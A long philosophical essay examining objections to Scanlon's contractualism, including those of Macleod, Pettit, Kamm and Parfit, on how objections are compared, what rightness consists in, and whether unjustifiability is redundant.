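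Different standards can't be her whole objection, however, since a principle that lets gardeners walk on the lawn also holds her to a different standard, and she would hardly mind that. She objects to the use of race, and "inappropriate" looks like a moral word. A contractualist could try to explain it by saying that gardeners need to cross the grass to do their work, whereas the racial exemption serves only to mark some people as inferior. Being marked as inferior is at least something that happens to her, and anyone has reason not to want it. But people surely mind it partly because they think they are entitled to the same standing as everyone else. Everson notes that Scanlon lets people reject principles for being unfair. Contractualists can probably explain what is wrong with cruelty without relying on moral judgments, but it is less clear that they can do the same for unfairness.

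### Comparing objections

Even if no one's objection to a principle appeals to moral considerations, people still have to decide whose objection is stronger. In *Contractualism, spare wheel, aggregation* (2002), Hooker compares the contractualist test to a spare wheel, which a car carries but does not run on. Suikkanen reports that Hooker and other critics suspect people apply the Rescue Principle by consulting moral views they already hold. Those views have not passed the contractualist test, so it is hard to see what the test contributes.

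In *Making Moral Judgements and Giving Reasons*, Macleod (2001) complains that Scanlon gives people too little guidance. He calls the theory "weakly regulated" and contrasts it with that of John Rawls, who asks which principles people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance that hides their identity from them. Rawls specifies what these people know and how they reason, whereas Scanlon asks us only to think carefully about what seem to be reasons. Macleod considers a follower of Thomas Hobbes, who based morality on mutual self-interest. This Hobbesian thinks that a person's situation and preferences may entitle him to reject a principle that Scanlon would have him accept. Scanlon has to say that the Hobbesian has misjudged the reasons. But Macleod has difficulty identifying any contractualist standard that the Hobbesian has violated, and suspects that he and Scanlon simply weigh the reasons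 differently.

Suikkanen begins his reply by distinguishing intuitions about which acts are wrong from intuitions about what each of us has reason to avoid in our own lives. He thinks the contractualist uses the second set to test the first, and nobody can be certain beforehand that the test will confirm the moral views they started with. Suikkanen admits that this probably misses the critics' point. People give different weights even to their own reasons, and some will exaggerate them to get the principles that suit them.

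Suikkanen therefore relies on the two kinds of correction already described, getting the facts right and judging other people's objections by the same standards as one's own. He adds that comparing reasons involves more than weighing feelings of importance against each other. Borrowing an idea from the philosopher Garrett Cullity, he describes someone who is about to hold a party for fun when an accident happens nearby. The accident makes having fun inappropriate, so fun is not merely outweighed but no longer counts in favour of the party at all. Suikkanen calls such considerations "underminers", and thinks people have to apply them consistently. If the manager says that the employee's distress doesn't count because she chose the job, he can't then complain that the office would be dull without his jokes, because he chose his job too.

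These checks show that people who compare objections can do more than repeat their moral opinions. But someone could be well informed and consistent while her moral convictions still influenced how much weight she gave each reason.

Sticking to things we can measure, such as hours of pain, would not avoid the problem. Scanlon points out that the strength of a person's reason to want relief differs from the number of hours she would suffer, and may depend on how badly off she would otherwise be. Someone has to judge how strong the reason is, even when everyone agrees on the quantities.

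In his 2025 paper, he looks for some reassurance that this judgment is not a moral one. Under a general principle of aid, each person might need help and might also have to give it. Each can therefore ask, as a matter of prudence, whether being able to demand help is worth being exposed to the same demand from others. If the answer to that question always settled whether one person's reasons are sufficient against another's, nobody would need a moral judgment.

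Scanlon then explains why the answers may differ. One person might reasonably choose to have the claim on others, and another might reasonably choose to be free of it (his example is a claim to other people's organs). Someone who rejects a principle makes that choice for both of them, so she also has to consider people's reasons for wanting to choose for themselves. He thinks the comparison between people might still be just a judgment about whether reasons are sufficient, but leaves the question open. Elsewhere in the paper he concedes that whether a small benefit is relevant to a decision at all can be, broadly speaking, a moral question.

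### Why Scanlon bars appeals to rights

Some moral content does seem to get into the test. Scanlon does not dispute this, but he denies that the content comes from the word "reasonable". When people call a selfish man unreasonable, they are criticising him morally, but the moral part of the criticism comes from their assumption about how much weight he should give to other people's interests. Scanlon says that the moral content of contractualism likewise comes from specifying which reasons count and how important they are. He thinks the requirements to consider everyone's personal reasons and to treat similar reasons of different people as equally important can plausibly be described as moral. These requirements also give him a reply to Macleod's Hobbesian, who violates the second if he counts his own reasons for more than other people's.

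Scanlon thinks that whether moral content is a fault in an account depends on what the account is supposed to do. Someone who wants to show that a landlord acted wrongly in entering a flat may appeal to the tenant's right to privacy. She argues in a circle only if she assumes her conclusion. Ross's theory explains right and wrong by appeal to basic duties such as keeping promises, and Scanlon thinks this may limit how much the theory explains but doesn't make it circular. He takes the same view of contractualism as an answer to the question of content. Relying on some moral claims would make it less complete, but he doesn't think that would be fatal.

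The question of acceptance is stricter, and it is why Scanlon bars appeals to rights. Suppose we held that nobody can reasonably reject a principle letting people keep their organs, because people have a right to them. A patient who needs a transplant could ask why she should accept that this right settles the matter. We would have no answer, because we would have assumed the authority that contractualism was supposed to explain. Scanlon would instead point to the reasons people, including the patient, have for wanting secure possession of their own organs.

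He defends the requirement of equal importance by saying that living with others on these terms is appealing, and that people can see the appeal without first accepting a claim about what they owe to anyone. Because this defense doesn't assume that people are morally entitled to equal consideration, he thinks he can keep the requirement even if he has to give up rights. The same standard can be applied to the woman at the lawn. She has an admissible objection if she can explain why people have reason not to want others to mark them as inferior, but not if she can say only that she has a right to equal treatment.

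This is a good reply to critics who think that any moral assumption makes contractualism circular. But Scanlon also wants to explain what it is for an act to be wrong, and to the extent that his comparisons rest on moral judgments, he has left part of that unexplained. He also acknowledges that the comparisons can be less clear than the moral verdicts they are meant to support. It seems obvious that a person may keep an organ that would do someone else more good, but much less obvious how the reasons on each side balance. He responds by asking what critics would offer instead, since those who treat the right to one's organs as a basic moral fact still have to give the patient who needs one some reason to accept it.

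## Pettit's argument that justifiability tracks something deeper

Suppose people can compare their objections to principles without first deciding which acts are wrong. The principles that survive will permit some acts and forbid others, and one can ask what the permitted acts have in common. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks any answer creates a problem for Scanlon. If the permitted acts share some feature that explains why they are justifiable, a moral theory should be about that feature. If they share nothing except being justifiable, Scanlon has to defend that claim, which Pettit finds very hard to believe.

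Pettit is a consequentialist. He thinks the right option is the one that best promotes values such as happiness and fairness, which count equally whoever is acting. He criticised Scanlon's book in the *Times Literary Supplement* in June 1999 and developed the argument in "Two Construals of Scanlon's Contractualism" (2000). His argument is about right acts as a class, whereas Thomson relies on one horrible act whose wrongness seems to need no explanation.

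### Red and U

Pettit uses "right" to mean "not wrong". We expect a right act to be one that virtuous people might choose and that we would be willing to recommend to anyone in the same position. We also expect it to be fair or kind or to have good results, and to be justifiable to others. Pettit thinks a theory of rightness treats one of these expectations as basic and derives the others from it. Consequentialists start from good results and Scanlon starts from justifiability, by which Pettit means justifiability to each person separately.

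On this account, an act is right if and only if the agent could justify it to every other person. Pettit thinks that, for Scanlon, we know this by reflection rather than observation. Scanlon also wants the claim to be more than a useful guide to right acts. Pettit contrasts it with the claim that a thing is red if and only if it is the colour of a ripe tomato. That claim is a useful guide to which things are red, but we learned it by looking at tomatoes, and it doesn't explain what redness is.

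Even a claim we can know by reflection may leave open the nature of the thing it describes. Anyone who understands the word "red" can see that a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. But red things also reflect light in a certain way, even when nobody is looking. How things look to us determines which physical property the word "red" refers to, but it doesn't tell us what that property is.

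Pettit contrasts "red" with "U", a joke term that the novelist Nancy Mitford popularised for whatever the best circles accepted. Cloth napkins and the word "lavatory" were U, while paper napkins and the word "bathroom" were non-U. A thing was U if and only if fashionable Londoners approved of it, and in this case being U consisted in just that approval, with nothing further to discover. The fashionable set changed what it approved of as soon as the middle classes began to catch up, so studying napkins would not have revealed what U things had in common.

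Pettit argues that Scanlon has a problem whether he thinks of rightness on the model of redness or on the model of being U. Pettit doesn't try to settle which model Scanlon uses.

### If rightness is like redness

On the model of redness, we recognise right acts by their justifiability, but their rightness is some further property. Pettit compares this with the theory of the British philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that in calling an act right we prescribe it for everyone in similar circumstances. Hare then asked which acts we could prescribe in this way, and argued that they are the ones that maximise happiness. Pettit thinks a contractualist should similarly use justifiability as a filter, and then try to say what the acts that pass it are like in themselves. Contractualism might still explain how we think about right and wrong, and even why we care about them, but its role would be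 to direct us to the importance of something else.

Pettit considers the objection that contractualists needn't look for what right acts have in common, since philosophers who accept the claim about normal observers don't feel obliged to investigate what red things have in common. He answers that looking red is a simple sensation, which someone could have without possessing the concept of red. Ordinary speakers can therefore suppose that red things have some unknown property that causes the sensation, and leave scientists to identify it. Judging an act justifiable is different, because we do it by noticing that the act is fair, or kind, or unlikely to cause resentment. Whatever unites right acts must therefore involve values we already understand, and we should be able to find it by thinking about real and imaginary cases.

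This seems right. It gives philosophers a reason to keep asking what right acts have in common, but it doesn't show that they will find something other than justifiability. Perhaps fairness, kindness and honesty all bear on whether an act is right because people have reason to object to unfair, unkind and dishonest treatment, which is the idea Scanlon started from.

It is also unclear whether the search would lead to consequentialism. Pettit gives maximising expected value as an example of a property that might lie behind justifiability, but one of his own cases counts against it. The case comes from *A consequentialist perspective on contractualism* (2000), his half of an exchange with Scanlon, and is quoted in Meneghello's *O contratualismo moral* (2021). A person is starving, and a group of rich people could relieve the poverty if each of them gave a certain amount. One of them gives that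 amount, but the others don't, so the gift makes little difference. Pettit says that the starving person has a complaint against the others but none against the contributor, who can therefore stand by and still act justifiably, while doing very badly by consequentialist standards. If he is right, acts can pass Scanlon's test without maximising value, so maximising value can't be what the test detects.

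Scanlon might not accept Pettit's verdict. If the contributor could save the starving person by giving slightly more, the Rescue Principle seems to require it, whatever the other rich people have done. The starving person's objection to a principle that let the contributor stop at her fair share would be much stronger than the contributor's objection to giving the extra. Pettit's verdict is more convincing if the contributor would have to give up nearly everything she owns. She would then have a serious objection to a principle that demanded this, whereas a consequentialist might well tell her to do it. So the justifiability test and maximising value probably do lead to different verdicts, though less often than Pettit's description suggests.

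### The sieve

If rightness is like being U, right acts have nothing in common except that people could justify them. Pettit thinks this leaves Scanlon unable to explain why some acts are justifiable and others aren't.

Pettit begins with a claim Scanlon accepts, that we decide whether an act is justifiable by considering whether it is, for example, cruel or unfair. Two acts can't differ in justifiability unless they differ in some respect of this kind. Every justifiable act therefore has what Pettit calls a profile of values, which explains why it is justifiable. One act might be justifiable because it is kind and only slightly unfair, and another because it is honest, although it hurts someone's feelings. But on the model of U, Scanlon has to deny that these profiles share anything that would explain why they all make acts justifiable.

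Pettit asks us to imagine a sieve that lets some pebbles through and not others. One kind of pebble passes because it is 0.2 inches across and another because it is 0.3 inches across. Both explanations are true, but there must be some general fact behind them, such as that every pebble that passes is less than 0.4 inches across. Similarly, if one kind of act is justifiable because of one profile of values and another because of a different profile, Pettit thinks the two profiles must share some feature other than making acts justifiable.

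He adds that without such a pattern, it is hard to see how we could use familiar cases to judge new ones. If the acts we have already judged justifiable have no pattern in their values, studying them will not tell us whether the next act is justifiable. He also wonders why ordinary people would consult values to decide whether an act is justifiable unless they assumed that the two were connected in some general way. Pettit's related paper on patterns in ethics, written with Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, appeared at about the same time.

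### What the mesh contributes

Pettit is surely right that the pebbles that pass through the sieve have something in common, since they are all less than 0.4 inches across. But their size explains why they pass only in combination with the size of the holes. If the holes were 0.25 inches wide, the larger pebbles would stay behind, although nothing about them had changed. In Scanlon's theory, the mesh corresponds to the reasons people have for objecting to principles, so to explain why certain acts are justifiable, we need to mention those reasons as well as what the acts are like.

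Pettit could reply that the pebbles still share a property of their own, their size, which we could measure without a sieve. They do because all the sieve's holes are the same size, but not every test picks out things that share such a property. Carbon monoxide is poisonous because it stops the blood from carrying oxygen, cyanide because it stops cells from using oxygen, and botulinum toxin because it blocks the signals from nerves to muscles. In each case the chemistry of the substance explains why it is poisonous, but no chemical structure is one that all poisons share and other substances lack. Poisons are alike in that each, in its own way, interferes with something the body needs.

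Being poisonous is therefore unlike being red, on Pettit's account of redness, because it consists in a relation to living bodies. It is also unlike being U, because fashionable Londoners could make paper napkins U by changing their minds, but nobody could make cyanide safe that way. Neither of Pettit's two models covers properties of this kind, and rightness may be one of them.

Scanlon could say that what right acts have in common is a relation between the reasons of different people. For each right act, the objections to a principle permitting it are not strong enough to reject that principle, given the objections others have to forbidding the act. This is a general pattern, but we can't find it by looking for a fixed amount of burden, as we could with the pebbles. Losing half an hour is not a sufficient objection to a principle that requires people to pull strangers out of ponds, but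 it may be a sufficient objection to one that requires them to keep strangers company at bus stops. The burden is the same in both cases, but the other person's reason for wanting help is different.

Meneghello makes a related point in Scanlon's defence. One person's personal reasons aren't automatically reasons for anyone else, so listing them doesn't yet explain why other people must accommodate them. Contractualism is supposed to explain why they must.

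The comparison with poison also suggests an answer to Pettit's question about why we consult values. A toxicologist studies the chemistry of a new substance because its effects on the body depend on its chemistry. She need not expect it to resemble other poisons. Similarly, an act's cruelty affects how strongly the victim could object to it, so we can have reason to ask whether an act is cruel without supposing that all wrong acts share the same profile of values.

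Pettit's best response would be to ask the same question about the objections themselves. The toxicologist can explain why different substances are harmful by saying what a body needs. Scanlon would have to say what makes one objection stronger than another, which brings back Pettit's suspicion that a common standard underlies the verdicts.

Suikkanen takes Scanlon to deny, against Pettit, that any single configuration of values determines how strong an objection is. He notes that Scanlon gave reasons to think that well-being, the most promising candidate, would not determine this. But he doesn't try to prove that no configuration could, and he cites Gerald Dworkin's view that contractualism would not be redundant even if one did.

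A simple case supports Dworkin. Suppose that the strength of an objection depended entirely on how much well-being the objector would lose. One principle would cost a single person ten units of well-being, and the only alternative would cost each of five people three units. A utilitarian adds up the losses and chooses the first principle, since ten is less than fifteen. If we instead compare the objections one to one, as Scanlon's 1998 procedure requires, we choose the alternative, because nobody's loss under it is greater than three. The contractualist has used the same scale as the utilitarian and reached the opposite verdict. Someone might ask why we should compare losses one to one instead of adding them, and the natural answer is that we have to justify the principle to each person. So the idea of justification would still be doing some work, even though Pettit would have found his common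 standard. (Since Scanlon has loosened the restriction on adding up objections, his current view might not give this verdict.)

If instead there is no common standard, Scanlon would have to rely on judgments about the strength of reasons that follow no formula. People seem able to make such judgments in other areas. A historian can learn from examples to tell strong evidence from weak, and can apply this skill to kinds of documents she hasn't seen before, though she could not state a rule that covers letters, coins and tax records. Pettit might say that her judgments must also have some hidden pattern, but then his argument applies to reasons of every kind and gives us no special ground for suspicion about contractualism.

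Pettit also faces a version of this problem. The values he mentions include fairness and kindness as well as happiness. If an act is kind but unfair, we can't say whether it maximises value overall without knowing how much kindness makes up for how much unfairness. Unless Pettit can supply a common standard for these values, "maximises value" gives right acts no more in common than "survives the comparison of objections" does. Hare avoids this because he recognises only happiness, but he then has to defend the much less plausible claim that nothing else matters in itself.

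The sieve argument therefore shows that Scanlon must do more than say that different acts are justifiable for different reasons. Much of what he must add is an account of how to compare the strength of objections. But the argument doesn't show that something other than justifiability must unite right acts.

### Right because justifiable, or justifiable because right

Pettit has another argument against identifying rightness with justifiability. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Pettit asks whether acts are justifiable because they are right, or right because they are justifiable. Scanlon has to say they are right because they are justifiable, just as he says, against the utilitarian, that justifiability comes first. Pettit thinks this reverses the way we ordinarily think. We decide whether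 we can justify an act partly by considering whether it is right. Similarly, we would say a painting pleases people because it is beautiful, not the other way around.

The painting example is less helpful than it looks, because whether a painting pleases people depends on how they actually respond, and justifiability in Scanlon's sense does not. A closer comparison would be a painting that people have good reason to enjoy. But it isn't obvious that its beauty gives them that reason, since calling it beautiful might just mean that there is a great deal in it worth enjoying.

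We also probably don't justify acts by first establishing that they are right. If a driver goes through a red light and someone asks how she can justify it, it won't help much to answer that it was the right thing to do. She might say instead that the road was clear and her passenger was having a heart attack. Those facts both justify what she did and make it right. Pettit and Scanlon can both accept this, so the way we justify our acts to one another doesn't settle whether rightness or justifiability is more fundamental.

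The usual worry about saying that things are holy because the gods love them is that the gods might have loved cruelty. Scanlon's view avoids this worry because whether someone can reasonably reject a principle depends on what living under it would do to her. A further difficulty is that if the gods have good reasons for loving what they love, those reasons seem to make things holy, and the love seems to add nothing. This is very close to Thomson's complaint about agreement.

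Here the analogy with contractualism seems to fail. The gods' reasons, as we are imagining them, all support the same conclusion, but the reasons of the two people at the pond conflict. So, as Paletta argued, listing the reasons can't replace comparing them. A critic can still follow Ross and compare the reasons directly. But that objection concerns what kind of comparison we should make, and the order of "right" and "justifiable" in ordinary speech doesn't help us answer it.

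Pettit has a stronger reason for appealing to ordinary thought, since Scanlon does so too. Pettit points out that Scanlon accepts contractualism largely because he finds its account of moral motivation truer to experience than any other he knows. It would be unfair for Scanlon to rely on how morality seems to us when it helps him and dismiss it when it doesn't. But the experience he relies on is caring whether we could defend our actions to other people, and we can care about that without any view on whether justifiability explains rightness or follows from it. It also matters little that we often judge an act right before we ask whether it is justifiable. What we notice first need not explain what we infer from it, just as a doctor may diagnose measles from a rash even though the infection explains the rash.

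In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit regards Scanlon's claim that wrongness consists in unjustifiability as a mistake. Scanlon could avoid the whole question by dropping the claim, but Pettit would then ask what wrongness does consist in, and the model of redness would apply again.

### Civility

Pettit rejects contractualism even as a test for rightness, because its verdicts conflict with consequentialist convictions that he wants to keep. But he thinks Scanlon's test picks out something real and morally important, which he calls *civility*.

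Pettit compares civility to friendship. When we learn what a friend is, we also pick up a code of friendship, although we may never have put it into words. He thinks we similarly pick up a code of civility for dealing with others as people who give and respond to reasons, as we do in conversation when nobody is threatening or manipulating anyone. This code shapes what we expect from others and what we assume they expect from us, and we feel resentment when someone breaks it. Pettit credits Scanlon with describing it better than anyone before him. But he thinks an act can be civil but wrong, or uncivil but right, and that civility doesn't have the absolute priority in our reasoning that rightness would have.

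When Pettit discussed the model of redness, he said that contractualists should look at the acts that pass their test and say what those acts are like in themselves. His own answer, surprisingly, is that they are acts in which people treat one another as owed reasons. That is hardly a rival to justifiability, and it has no more to do with the total amount of good than justifiability does. Someone who agreed with Pettit about civility would therefore have no ground for saying that acts are unjustifiable merely because of the harm they cause.

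Pettit and Scanlon still disagree about how much civility matters. Their disagreement is partly verbal, since Scanlon also limits his theory to what people owe to one another and allows that we use "wrong" more broadly. But Pettit thinks it can be right to treat someone in a way we couldn't justify to that person when enough good would come of it, whereas Scanlon treats justifiability as a limit on what each of us may do rather than a goal to promote. Pettit's position comes from his consequentialist convictions, which he brings in separately, and neither the sieve nor the Euthyphro question supports it.

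In *Two sources of morality*, Pettit (2001) later traced the two ways of thinking to different origins. He argues that creatures who reason together come to recognise moral considerations by two routes. One starts from the special standing they give to discourse as a way of dealing with one another, and leads towards duties and constraints. The other leads towards goals. Pettit presents the two as rivals for our allegiance. This helps explain why Scanlon's theory would appeal even to people who end up rejecting it.

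In *A Contractualist Reply*, his half of the 2000 exchange, Scanlon suggests that he and Pettit agree about more than one might think. As Meneghello quotes him, both sides can recognise reasons to do what friendship or civility involves, and reasons to want a life in which one is moved by such reasons. They disagree about how these two kinds of reason are connected. Suppose a woman visits a friend in hospital. She has a reason to go because her friend is ill and lonely, and a reason to want friendships of this kind in her life. A consequentialist will presumably say that the visit is worth making, ultimately, because friendship makes people's lives better. The consequentialist can agree that it would be a little chilling if she had this in mind at the bedside, and can add that people make better friends when they don't think about it.

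## Kamm and Parfit on what wrongness is and what makes acts wrong

Maya's bank account may be overdrawn because she paid a plumber £400. Her brother's is overdrawn because he went to Lisbon for a week. The reasons differ, but in both cases being overdrawn means having a balance below zero.

Scanlon relies on the same distinction between what a property is and what gives a thing that property. Cruelty can make an act wrong, but on his view the act's wrongness is its unjustifiability. He treats goodness in much the same way. As Suikkanen explains in *Buck-Passing Accounts of Value*, Scanlon thinks that being good is having other properties that give people reasons to value the thing that has them. A novel might be good because it is funny and a bridge because it stays up, but being good is not the same property as being funny or staying up.

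Scanlon's reply to Thomson relies on this distinction. If unjustifiability is what wrongness is, it doesn't have to appear on the list of things that make torture wrong, just as a negative balance doesn't have to appear on Maya's list of expenses. The American philosopher Frances Kamm suggests a different basis for morality, which might leave no role for unjustifiability. Parfit argues that Scanlon's theory becomes trivial if "wrong" simply means "unjustifiable".

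### Kamm and the value of persons

Kamm discussed Scanlon's book in "Owing, Justifying, and Rejecting" (*Mind*, 2002). Suikkanen counts her among the critics who think that the facts that make it reasonable to reject a principle already make the act wrong. On this view, the reason not to punch people is that it hurts them, and the reason not to shoot them is that they die. In Stepanians and Frauchiger's *Reason, Justification, and Contractualism* (2021), a collection of essays on his work with his replies, Scanlon quotes Kamm's recommendation that he adopt "the simple idea that the value of persons is objectively great".

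This idea could compete with contractualism. If the person in the pond has great value, it matters a great deal whether she drowns, and the passer-by has a strong reason to pull her out. She could also reject a principle that lets him walk on, but a critic can see this as just a result of how bad drowning would be for her. Scanlon himself states the objection in much the same way.

In reply, Scanlon contrasts two views of what is special about human beings. On one view, people have a particular kind of value, so it is bad when they suffer and we have reason to prevent it. He thinks Kamm may be recommending this view, and he credits the contrast to the philosopher Victor Tadros, who takes the opposite side. On Scanlon's own view, people are special because they themselves have reasons, including reasons to object to certain kinds of treatment. He explains his reaction to Singer's famine article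 by saying that the starving people had reasons for wanting help and he was failing to respond to them. He calls this reflection the *remorse test*. How it is appropriate to feel bad about a wrong act is supposed to indicate what kind of wrong it is and what kind of fact makes it wrong.

The remorse test is suggestive but fairly weak evidence against Kamm. Someone who thinks every human life is precious might read the same article and be struck mainly by the waste of so many lives. It's hard to see how Scanlon could show that her remorse is less appropriate than his. The test has also misled Scanlon before, when, by his own account, he moved too quickly from it to his original ban on adding up different people's objections.

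A better reply to Kamm is that the great value of persons leaves too much undecided. Scanlon makes a similar complaint about the idea that we must not treat people as mere means. That idea implies limits on what we may do to one person for the sake of others, but it doesn't explain what those limits are or why they exist. Suppose a patient will die without a kidney, and a healthy stranger could spare one. Both have great value, so we can't tell from their value alone whether a surgeon may take the stranger's kidney by force.

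Kamm says more about such limits in *Intricate ethics*, where she examines many distinctions in how people bring about states of affairs. She offers a replacement for the simple distinction between harming and not aiding. She also revises, and in part abandons, the idea that an act's permissibility depends on whether the agent intends a harm or merely foresees it. She then asks whether it matters that the people affected are near or far away, or that agents act together or independently. On such a theory, the surgeon who takes the kidney and the stranger who refuses to give it might be in quite different moral positions, even if somebody dies either way. So even if distinctions like these replaced unjustifiability, it wouldn't follow that acts are wrong simply because of the harm they do.

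Scanlon considers a rival approach that would suit such distinctions. It starts from judgments about cases, looks for the principles that best fit them, and takes those principles to explain why acts are wrong. He thinks this would leave out any general account of why those are the right principles. He prefers to ask what interests a principle protects and how far it sets back other interests. The right to privacy, for example, gives people some control over who can observe them and what others can find out. If someone fits a doorbell camera that also films the house opposite, we can ask whether the neighbours need protection from this and how a restriction would burden the camera's owner. A bare list of rights might not cover such cameras. But Scanlon admits that every explanation has to end somewhere, and may have to end in principles like those on the list.

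### Parfit's charge of triviality

Parfit states Scanlon's formula roughly as the claim that an act is wrong just when it violates some principle that no one could reasonably reject. (Scanlon prefers to say that people could reasonably reject any principle that permits the act, and could reject it for that reason. Parfit's argument doesn't depend on the difference.) Parfit then asks what "wrong" means in the formula. If it simply means that the act violates such a principle, substituting that meaning turns the formula into the claim that an act violates such a principle just when it violates such a principle.

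Parfit calls this a concealed tautology. A utilitarian could accept it without changing any of her moral views. She might agree that taking the stranger's kidney is wrong in Scanlon's sense, but still hold that the surgeon ought to take it.

But an account of what something is need not be trivial. A child may know that her parents dread being overdrawn, and that the bank charges them a fee for it, without knowing what being overdrawn is. She learns something when her mother explains that it means having a balance below zero. Scanlon replies to Parfit similarly in the Stepanians and Frauchiger collection. People are sure that some acts are wrong and that they have strong reason not to do them, but they are less sure exactly which acts are wrong or what the reason is. Scanlon offers contractualism as an interpretation of this rough idea. Unlike a tautology, the interpretation could be mistaken,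 for example if some plainly wrong acts turned out to be justifiable, or if people had no reason to care about justifying themselves to others.

In the introduction to *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon admits a related danger in having narrowed his theory from morality in general, its subject in 1982, to "what we owe to each other". The theory risks triviality, because the new phrase might only name whatever the theory happens to fit. He answers with the remorse test. What we feel about ruining a canyon differs from what we feel about injuring someone or breaking a promise, so he thinks these are different kinds of wrong.

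The remorse test seems more convincing here than it did against Kamm. Scanlon needs it only to show that wronging a person differs from ruining a canyon, and most people would probably agree that it does, whatever they think explains the difference.

### The repair and its price

Parfit thought Scanlon's book the best work on ethics of the twentieth century, and he wanted to save its theory from triviality. He proposed that Scanlon should say that unjustifiability *makes* acts wrong in other senses of the word, rather than that it is what wrongness is. Parfit suggested three such senses, in which an act might be wrong because the agent can't justify it to others, because the agent is to blame for it, or because it gives the agent reason for remorse and other people reason for indignation.

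The first of these senses is close to Scanlon's own, although Scanlon describes reasonable rejection as a "stylized" form of justifiability, so the two need not be identical. Blameworthiness is more clearly a different property. A driver who has just heard that his father has died might cut into a line of traffic without looking. People could reasonably reject any principle that lets drivers do this, but he may not be much to blame. (The example is a little awkward for Parfit too, since he would have to add that unjustifiable acts are blameworthy only when the agent has no excuse.)

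In Maya's case, Parfit's repair would be like saying that a negative balance makes her account subject to a fee. This is informative because being subject to a fee differs from having a negative balance, so the repair avoids the tautology. But it also means that unjustifiability is again one of the things that make acts wrong, which Scanlon's distinction had allowed him to avoid saying.

Suppose a man beats up his neighbour over a parking space. On Scanlon's original view, the neighbour's injuries make the beating wrong and its unjustifiability is its wrongness, so the two aren't rival explanations. On Parfit's version, both help to explain why the beating is wrong in a further sense, such as being an act that gives the man reason for remorse. A critic can then say that the injuries already give him ample reason for remorse, and ask what the unjustifiability adds. Scanlon could no longer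 reply that he never meant unjustifiability to be one of the things that make an act wrong.

Parfit answers that unjustifiability might be one of the *highest-level* wrong-making properties, with others falling under it. The neighbour's injuries would then make the beating wrong by giving him grounds to reject principles that permit it, so unjustifiability would not be a further property alongside the injuries. The fact that an act breaks a promise would make it wrong in the same general way.

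How well this works depends on what people may cite when they reject a principle. Parfit imagines a community that adopts an energy policy which is slightly better for people now but greatly lowers the quality of life more than a century later. The policy also affects who is born, and the people who live under the worse conditions would never have existed if the community had chosen differently. Their lives are worth living, so the policy seems worse for no one. If people can cite only personal reasons, it appears nobody could reject a principle permitting the policy. Yet Parfit thinks the policy may be wrong, because it makes things go much worse.

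Scanlon could accept that bad outcomes sometimes make acts wrong even when nobody can object to them on personal grounds. But unjustifiability would then be one of several features that make acts wrong, and others could outweigh it. Parfit says an act that is wrong in Scanlon's sense might even be justified if it prevented things from going much worse.

Parfit would rather let people cite the badness of outcomes when they reject principles. Unjustifiability could then apply to both the energy policy and the beating, and might unify all the more particular facts that make acts wrong. But it becomes harder to see what people's objections contribute. Someone who rejects the principle permitting the policy would only be pointing out that the policy makes things go worse, which we could have said without mentioning principles.

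Scanlon suggests another possibility, which he hasn't worked out. He asks whether anyone living under such bad conditions would have reason to object to a principle that allows those conditions, even if she owes her existence to the policy. If so, she has a personal objection. If not, he would explain the wrongness of the policy simply by its bad results, and he says there would then be little basis for thinking that the policy wrongs her.

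### How far Scanlon accepted the repair

Scanlon once came close to adopting Parfit's proposal. In his 2004 replies, where he offered to drop his claim about the property of wrongness, he also described a two-step explanation, which Parfit quotes. First, the harm an act causes may make it reasonable to reject a principle permitting the act, and so make the act wrong in the contractualist sense. Second, being wrong in that sense makes the act morally wrong in a more general sense. In a 2016 talk, a few months before his death, Parfit said he believed that Scanlon might now accept the proposal.

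Scanlon didn't accept it. In his reply in the Stepanians and Frauchiger collection, he returns to the view that contractualism is an account of what wrongness is, at least for one distinct kind of wrongness. His main argument is that what makes an act wrong is usually something specific, such as serious harm the agent could easily have avoided. Unjustifiability is much more general, since it belongs to acts that are wrong for different reasons. He thinks a moral theory should explain in what sense all these acts are wrong.

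This argument is not decisive, because a very general property can still be what *makes* acts wrong. Many utilitarians think that acts are wrong because they fail to produce the most well-being, without thinking that this is what wrongness is. Parfit's highest-level property would be just as general as Scanlon's. The generality of unjustifiability makes it a suitable candidate for wrongness itself, which is about all Scanlon claims for it, but doesn't rule out the repair.

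Parfit also argues that Scanlon's view makes real moral disagreement impossible. Suppose a contractualist says the surgeon acts wrongly in taking the kidney, and a utilitarian denies it. If the contractualist means only that the act is wrong in Scanlon's sense, the utilitarian need not disagree with him. Parfit concludes that the two must share some other sense of "wrong".

Scanlon replies that people with different theories of wrongness can still disagree about how best to understand the ordinary idea of it, and about which standard people have most reason to accept as an authority over their conduct. He thinks some disputes are about values other than what we owe to each other. If one person is distressed by damage to a wilderness that affects nobody's life, and another thinks there is nothing to be distressed about, they are disagreeing about whether the wilderness has a value of its own.

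This seems enough to explain how the contractualist and the utilitarian can disagree, but it brings Scanlon closer to Parfit. Parfit could say that an act is wrong, in a sense both sides understand, when it violates the standard that people have most reason to live by. The contractualist would then be claiming that unjustifiable acts are wrong in that sense. Scanlon would probably answer that this is a question about what people have reason to do, not about a further kind of wrongness. For the redundancy objection, it doesn't matter much who is right. On either description, the neighbour's injuries are grounds for objecting to a principle, and unjustifiability belongs to the standard by which we judge the act, so the two would not be rival explanations of why the act is wrong.

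### When one explanation excludes another

A critic who calls unjustifiability redundant has to assume that if the basic facts about an act are enough to explain why it is wrong, no higher-order fact can help to explain it. The appeal to the value of persons threatens contractualism, and Parfit's repair leads to redundancy, only if something like this assumption is true. Parfit doesn't seem to accept it, since he thinks a higher-level property can explain why acts are wrong alongside the lower-level properties that fall under it.

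The assumption is false as a general rule. Maya's payments and earnings that month were together enough to trigger the bank's fee, and her negative balance also explains it. The plumber's bill led to the fee only because it took her balance below zero. If her wages had arrived a day earlier, the same bill would not have led to a fee, and she would still have been charged if she had spent the £400 on shoes instead.

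In other cases the assumption does hold, as in Scanlon's example of people walking across the dunes behind a beach. So many people do this that the erosion destroys a habitat for plants and birds, though staying off the dunes would be only mildly inconvenient. Someone could object that the walkers act wrongly because others have reason to reject a principle that permits the walking, but she would only be drawing attention to the damage, which has nothing to do with how the principle affects her own life. Scanlon concludes that the walking is wrong directly because it destroys the dunes, and that no failure of justifiability is involved. The basic facts therefore make the higher-order explanation redundant in this case.

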